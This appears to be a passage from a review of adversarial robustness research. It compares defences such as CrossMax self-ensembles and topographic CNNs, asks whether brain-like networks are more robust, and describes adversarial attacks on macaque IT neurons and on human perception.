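The other half of the defence, which is not biological, combines predictions from several of a network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes the final layer represent a picture of a dog as a car, the middle layers often still represent it as a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores, and finally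 takes the median or the $k$-th highest value for each class.

Suppose an image shows a dog. Two layers score dog and car at (3, 1) and (4, 1), but an attack has pushed the last layer's scores to (0, 10). The averages are 2.3 for dog and 4 for car, so the one attacked layer makes the answer wrong. CrossMax turns the scores into (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−10, 0), then takes the medians. These are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer is still dog.

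At the standard budget of 8/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. These scores would have matched the leading models on CIFAR-10 and beaten them on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised them to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the network also tended to produce changes that people could recognise, such as features of the target class, as researchers had previously seen with robust networks.

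Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the networks from the released code and strengthened the attack step by step. They used 100 test images and repeated each measurement ten times. Their starting score on CIFAR-10 was lower than the published 72% because the larger models that achieved it were not public.

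| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD through a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two such attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

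On CIFAR-10, the final score is about chance. As with the noisy wavelet networks of Su and Kempe, plain PGD caused more errors than AutoAttack. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then testing it on the real defence. CrossMax had been masking gradients, probably because the median depends on one layer at a time, and the layer it depends on keeps changing as the attack progresses.

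Recognisable perturbations had not guaranteed robustness, and two existing checks would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the randomness fixed. They also altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

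The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's result instead of the original image. After four rounds the perturbation had reached about 31/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

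Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network under a correctly bounded attack, and called the result preliminary. He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images, most people agreed with the network that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two images and a short list of possible answers, but it fits the finding that strong attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models also mislead people. Excusable errors would still have to be very common to account for a gap of 50 points.

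### Neighbouring units that behave alike

In the visual cortex, cells that lie close together tend to respond to similar things. Topographic networks copy this arrangement by giving each unit a place on a grid and training neighbours to be alike. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, compared two ways of doing so in small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They arranged the 121 units of the second-to-last layer in an 11 by 11 grid and minimised

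$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{(i,j)}\,\|w_i-w_j\|_2$$

where $w_i$ is the list of weights through which unit $i$ receives its input, and the mean covers all pairs of immediate neighbours. The alternative loss left the weights free and penalised low correlation between neighbours' responses.

Similar weights guarantee similar responses. If $h$ is the input to the layer, and the units have equal biases, then before any threshold

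$$|w_i\cdot h-w_j\cdot h|\le\|w_i-w_j\|_2\,\|h\|_2$$

for every possible $h$, including one that an attacker has altered. The loss on responses gives no such guarantee, and training found a shortcut. Some pairs of units became almost identical while others stayed unrelated, and no smooth map formed. The loss on weights did produce smooth maps, and it also made neighbours' responses more alike than the loss designed for that purpose.

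The gains in robustness were mostly against damage inside the network. When Truong and Hasson added random noise to the weights between the grid and the output, the networks with similar weights lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy on MNIST, compared with 10 to 20% for those with similar responses. The networks with similar weights also did better than ordinary networks in this test. They generally withstood noise in the images better than the networks with similar responses, but matched or sometimes beat ordinary networks only with the strongest penalty. Strong penalties also lowered clean accuracy by up to 3%.

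This pattern makes sense if the benefit comes from redundancy. When many units carry the same signal, independent errors in their output weights partly cancel. A disturbance in the image reaches all of those units through nearly the same weights, so it shifts them together and the shifts do not cancel. An adversarial perturbation would also shift them together, and the inequality above limits only how much neighbours differ, not how far they can move as a group. Truong and Hasson did not test adversarial attacks, so whether a topographic layer helps against them remains open.

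## Whether brain-like models are more robust, and whether neurons are robust themselves

Researchers can also test the link between brains and robustness by measuring how closely existing networks resemble the visual cortex and checking whether the closer ones are harder to fool. A finding from such a comparison led Dapello and colleagues to build the VOneBlock. Copying the brain also makes sense only if the brain's neurons are robust, which researchers have now tested by attacking neurons directly.

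### Networks that predict V1 responses

Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet, three of them with adversarial training. The brain data came from 102 neurons in macaque V1, recorded while the monkeys viewed 450 images of textures and noise. For each network, they fitted a regression on nine tenths of the images to predict the neurons' responses from the network's activations, then measured how much of the variance it explained on the rest. They measured robustness as average accuracy under PGD at the three weaker VOneNet budgets, such as 1/1020 in the L-infinity norm.

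The V1 score and robustness had a correlation of 0.85 across all 30 networks. Without the three adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.73, so the V1 score still accounts for about half of the variance in robustness among the other 27. At four times the budget, the correlation across all 30 was 0.82, but most ordinary networks scored close to zero, so this figure probably depends heavily on the three adversarially trained ones.

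The three adversarially trained networks explained more V1 variance than any other network in the comparison. As with spatial frequencies, robustness training can make a network resemble V1 without any neural data. The correlation therefore does not show that matching V1 makes a network robust.

The VOneNets provide a more direct test of whether a good match to V1 is enough for robustness, because the versions with and without noise match V1 about equally well but differ greatly in robustness. The full model explains 37.5% of the variance, more than any network without adversarial training and in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained ones. If a good match were enough, the version without noise should be about as robust as the adversarially trained networks, but it is only slightly more robust than an ordinary ResNet50.

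The V1 score probably misses this difference because the noise averages to zero. The noise changes how much a unit's response varies between presentations but not its average response, and the regression uses only average responses. The score therefore does not capture the noise, the component that contributed most to the network's robustness. Dapello and colleagues wrote that the relationship between V1 match and robustness was far from resolved.

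### Larger sets of networks and benchmarks

Kong, Margalit and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) with 40 networks and different recordings, from 166 macaque V1 neurons. The correlation between robustness and V1 predictivity was 0.77. Fourteen of the networks had some form of robustness training, so part of this correlation reflects the difference between networks with and without such training rather than a trend within each group.

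They also tested a possible mechanism. Principal components analysis splits a population's responses to many images into independent patterns, ordered by how much they vary. In V1 the variance of the $n$-th pattern falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. The early patterns mostly follow coarse features of the image and the later ones fine features. With $\alpha=1$, the hundredth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the tenth pattern. With $\alpha=0.5$ it has almost a third, so fine detail makes up much more of the response. A theory by Stringer and colleagues predicts that when $\alpha$ is below 1, a tiny change in the image can change the response without limit.

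Networks trained for robustness generally had a higher exponent than ordinary networks with the same architecture, as the theory predicts, although it was still well below 1 in the two pairs examined most closely. Across all 40 networks, the exponent had a correlation of only 0.36 with robustness, and even this depended on the regression method. Similarity to the spatial-frequency preferences of macaque V1 correlated more strongly with robustness, at 0.54. The exponent therefore predicted robustness less well than the general V1 score did, even though there is a theoretical reason for it to matter.

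Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, widened the question from V1 to brain-likeness in general. They took 118 models from Brain-Score, a public library that rates vision models on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model with recordings from brain areas such as V1, V4 and IT, others compare it with people's behaviour, and others measure its performance on altered images. They attacked every model with AutoAttack at L-infinity budgets of a quarter, a half and one grey level.

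A model's average score on the neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, a correlation of about 0.36. The behavioural average explained 7%, and only at the smallest budget. The average score on altered images explained the most, up to 27%. At the two larger budgets, scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages. They included V1 and V2 responses to textures, and tests of whether a model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. The V1 benchmark appears to use the recordings from the original VOneNet comparison. The strong correlation in that study may therefore partly reflect its stimuli, although Kong and colleagues also found a strong correlation using photographs and other synthetic images.

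Hoak and colleagues left out all seven VOneNets in the library because AutoAttack could not run on them. They blamed altered or masked gradients and suggested that earlier work had overestimated these networks' robustness, but a failure to run doesn't show that it had. Su and Kempe did run AutoAttack, in its version for randomised defences, on a network with a VOneBlock. Without the VOneNets, the study by Hoak and colleagues also lacked the networks designed specifically to resemble V1.

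### Agreement on individual images

A regression can find brain-like information in a network even if the network barely uses it to classify images. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) therefore compared only the information that separates one category from another.

To compare a monkey with a network on two categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the direction in the space of the monkey's neural responses that best separates the categories, and did the same for the network's activations. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like or plane-like the image is to that monkey or network. They then correlated the two sets of positions across images of the same category. The correlation is high if the cars that look most like planes to the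 monkey also look most like planes to the network. A monkey and a network can both be highly accurate and still have a low correlation.

Noisy recordings lower any correlation, so they split each set of neurons or units into halves and calculated

$$\rho=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

where $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between halves from different observers, and $r_{\text{self}}$ the typical correlation between two halves of the same observer. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5. The monkey data covered 3,200 images of eight kinds of object and 100 neurons in V4 and IT from each of two macaques.

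| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger image sets with monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks much more like each other but no more like the monkeys. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70.

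These results are compatible with the experiments in which networks trained on IT recordings were more robust. Making a network more like IT can improve its robustness even if training for robustness doesn't make it more like IT. The results also concern later areas than the V1 studies, and adversarial training might make a network's early layers more brain-like without changing how its last layers separate categories. However, two monkeys and 200 neurons are a small sample, and the figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals.

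### Images that set robust classifiers against each other

If robust networks classify images as people do, their labels should also match people's on unusual images. Reznik and colleagues tested this with controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two classifiers give different labels. They used the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks from earlier: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

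To make an image, they assigned one category to the first network and another to the second, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator to minimise

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the first network gives to category $A$, and $f_2(B\mid x)$ the probability that the second gives to $B$. The loss is close to zero only when each network is confident of its own category. The generator had learned from photographs, so the results contained object-like forms instead of abstract patterns. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

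The final set had 1,008 images, covering every pair of the four networks and every ordered pair of eight categories. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two categories and stating how sure they were. Each network predicted individual choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy on the images designed to test it. The majority vote of the other people who saw the same image predicted those choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The networks did no better when people were certain of their answer.

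The experiment's design fixes the average agreement over the four networks at 50%, because the two networks in each comparison always give opposite answers and each person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. The informative finding is that no single network did much better than the rest. A network that shared people's category boundaries could have agreed with them in most of its comparisons. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, they found that such a network would have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

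Networks that were not used to make an image give a fairer estimate of how often networks agree with people. When the same four networks judged images made for other pairs of networks, they matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks matched them 67.3% of the time on average, while two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

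This comparison includes no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training helped. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with small images by Golan and colleagues (2020). In that experiment, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Robustness may well bring networks closer to people while leaving a large gap.

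The gap makes sense because adversarial training makes a network's output stable only within a small ball around each training photograph. It doesn't directly control where the boundary between lions and race cars falls in the space between photographs, where the controversial images lie.

### Sensitive directions in models of the brain

Robust networks look more brain-like when tested with very small changes to a photograph. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, modelled three areas of the human brain that respond most to faces, bodies and places. Each model was a trained network with a linear readout fitted to fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The researchers then looked for small image perturbations that changed the predicted brain response.

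Models based on different ordinary networks predicted the recordings about equally well, but tiny perturbations could change their predictions drastically. A perturbation that worked on one model had little effect on another. Models based on adversarially trained networks were more stable and were sensitive in more of the same directions, so perturbations transferred between them more easily.

The perturbations from robust models were also easier to interpret. McNeal and Ratan Murty increased the size of each perturbation until it had a fixed effect on the prediction. Those from robust models added or removed face-like features for the face area and altered the background scene for the place area. Those from ordinary models had the same effect with changes too small to show anything recognisable.

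"Brain-like" here means consistent with what these areas are known to prefer. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the altered images to any brain, which they list as a limitation. The robust models shared one architecture, ResNet-50, and differed only in how strongly they had been trained, so they could easily agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the brain. In the monkey comparison, for example, adversarially trained networks were close to one another but far from the animals.

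Experiments on animals offer some support. In work by Prince and colleagues (2026), cited by Reznik and colleagues, images from adversarially trained networks controlled neural responses more strongly than images from ordinary networks did. Robust networks may therefore be sensitive to many of the same small changes as the brain but still draw the boundaries between categories in different places.

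### Attacking neurons in inferior temporal cortex

The evidence so far treats the brain as the robust system that networks fall short of. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested that assumption on individual recording sites in macaque IT. For a site with response $r_i(x)$ to image $x$, they defined its sensitivity as

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

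where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered images. A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation typically shifts the response by as much as one photograph's response normally differs from the average. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts spikes per second and the activations of artificial units on the same scale.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron, so the attack went through a substitute model, which the experiment improved day by day:

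1. The researchers attached a linear readout for 21 IT sites to an adversarially trained ResNet50.
2. They used PGD on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response as far as possible.
3. They showed the clean and altered images to a monkey for 100 milliseconds each and counted spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the new responses and repeated the process with new photographs, for six days in total.

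At an L2 budget of 1, the shift they achieved grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. That budget is smaller than the L2 change from turning one pixel from black to white. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, it changes each pixel value by about two thirds of a grey level.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. All 21 sites were vulnerable, and the attack found effective perturbations near most starting images.

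The method makes the neurons look more robust by comparison, because Guo and colleagues attacked the artificial units with exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts, while the attack on IT depended on an imperfect model. An attack using a better model could only produce larger shifts, so the measured sensitivity of these sites is a lower bound. How far the result generalises is less certain, since it comes from a few sites recorded over a few days.

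Perturbations could also reverse a site's preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of L2 length 2.5 raised its response to a dog picture to the level of its preferred category. Across 17 sites, the average length needed was 4.0. At a length of 10, sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred category, although the altered pictures usually looked nothing like that category.

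People hardly noticed the smallest of these changes. In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and reported whether they were identical. When the change had an L2 length of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did well on check trials with two different photographs, so inattention does not explain the result.

If the measurement holds more widely, it limits how much robustness a network can gain by copying IT. Training an ordinary network's units with a loss that makes them behave like IT neurons could make them much less sensitive, which fits the robustness gains from training on IT recordings. But single IT neurons are no more stable than the units that adversarial training already produces, so there is no obvious reason why matching them one by one would make a network more robust than adversarial training does.

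### Fooling people and monkey neurons

Larger image changes can shift both neural responses and people's reports from one category to another. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered pictures of human faces, monkey faces and random noise to make each pass for another of these categories. They recorded from face-selective IT neurons in two macaques that only had to look at a fixed point, and trained a classifier to read the category from the neurons' combined responses. They ran the behavioural test on people, who had at least a second to view each picture.

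They measured the size of a change as the mean squared difference between pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale. They tested sizes from 200 to 800, or typical changes of 14 to 28 grey levels per pixel. The table gives the best success rate of any method at the largest size, and the size needed to succeed half the time.

| Intended change | Neurons, success | People, success | People, size needed | Networks, size needed |
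|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 750 | 2.1 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% | 550 | 4.3 |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% | 70 | 5,310 |

The 69% for neurons means little, because blurring or otherwise degrading the monkey faces had a similar effect. Images designed to fool a group of ordinary networks were almost useless for fooling neurons or people.

For the two changes between kinds of face, the squared difference needed to fool people was more than 100 times that needed to fool networks. Squaring exaggerates the gap, and in L2 length, which most attacks use, people needed changes about 11 to 19 times as large. Even that ratio is probably too high, because the attacks on networks could use exact gradients. The networks also had no adversarial training. The result reversed for noise, where people readily saw a face after a slight change but networks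 needed an enormous one.

Guo and colleagues objected that these perturbations, with L2 lengths of 21 to 43, were all clearly visible. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that an L2 change of about 20 is enough to paste in a different object, so a successful attack at this scale may simply have changed what the picture shows.

Attempts to fool people with smaller or less meaningful changes have had weaker effects. According to Yuan and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) biased people's answers with images designed to fool networks, but only with viewing times so short that accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 65%. Yuan and colleagues found that the same technique barely worked with longer viewing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle perturbations do sway people's choices,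 but this effect is much milder than the confident errors networks make, such as labelling an elephant as a clock.

Other experiments tested whether people can predict how a network will label an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could do this for many kinds of image, including altered photographs and patterns resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, finding that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer, agreement fell almost to chance. Even strong agreement would not have shown that people are vulnerable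 to adversarial images, since someone can guess how a network will mislabel an image without making the same mistake.

All of these attacks on people were designed using a substitute for the human visual system, usually an artificial network. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's (2015) suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial examples, which stay hidden because experimenters cannot target one individual precisely. The IT experiment gives this idea some support, because its attacks became much stronger once the model had been trained on the animal's own responses.

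### How sensitive neurons could support stable perception

Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that perception seems robust when individual neurons are so sensitive. They suggested that primate vision may be less robust than it seems, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the IT population or in an area that receives its output.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox. There would be one only if a few neurons each represented a category, so that an error in one neuron would mislead the animal. If many neurons share the information, robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

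A simple model of pooling, like the one for the VOneBlock's noise, shows why. Suppose a later area adds up the responses of 1,000 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the sum has a standard deviation of about 32. An attack that shifts one neuron by 3, or three of its standard deviations, moves the sum by less than a tenth of the sum's standard deviation. An attack that shifts every neuron by only 0.1 in the same direction moves the sum by 100, more than three standard deviations. The size of the shift in individual neurons therefore doesn't determine how much an attack affects a decision based on their sum.

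In their comment, Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey was not fooled, but the experiment did not test what the monkey saw. They show that sensitive neurons are compatible with robust perception, but not that perception is robust. The model also suggests that the most important attack would target the combined signal rather than a single site.

Later work from the same laboratory moved in that direction. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, chose a pattern of change across about ten IT sites and searched for image perturbations that would produce it. If $\Delta$ is the change in the population's response and $\hat u$ the chosen direction, they split it into an intended part and a side effect:

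$$\Delta=(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u+\Delta_{\perp}$$

The search maximised the intended shift and kept the side effects small. In experiments on three monkeys, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal variation, or about two thirds of the usual range between their weakest and strongest responses. Adjusted for the number of sites, it was 2.6 times as large as the side effects.

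The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that the neural code is degenerate, meaning that many different states of IT correspond to the same percept. For example, if a later area receives only the sum of two neurons' activity, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 changes the state of IT but not the signal to the later area. An attack that shifts IT in such directions would not change the percept, however large the shift.

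Another possible explanation is that the rest of IT's roughly 10 million neurons continued to signal the original object while the ten recorded sites changed. Either explanation would fit the face experiments, where even clearly visible changes moved the population's category signal from human to monkey in only a fifth of cases. That is much less often than the reversals at single sites would suggest, although the two studies used different attacks.

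Eye movements may also help, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested for microsaccades. Gaziv and colleagues' model predicted that no single perturbation would have an average effect when added to many different images, so each image needed its own. A pattern printed on a real object would fall on a different part of the retina, in a different context, each time the eyes moved, so its effects might largely cancel over a few glances. In the laboratory, by contrast, the monkeys held their gaze still and the experimenters recalculated the perturbation for every picture.

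Testing these explanations requires recording a monkey's neurons and decisions together while showing it images designed to change those decisions. Guo and colleagues proposed the behavioural part of this experiment, in which a model learns from each round of answers and designs the next round of images. If small perturbations still failed to change the monkey's choices after many rounds, but continued to change the responses of its IT neurons, the stability would have to come from how the brain combines or reads those responses.
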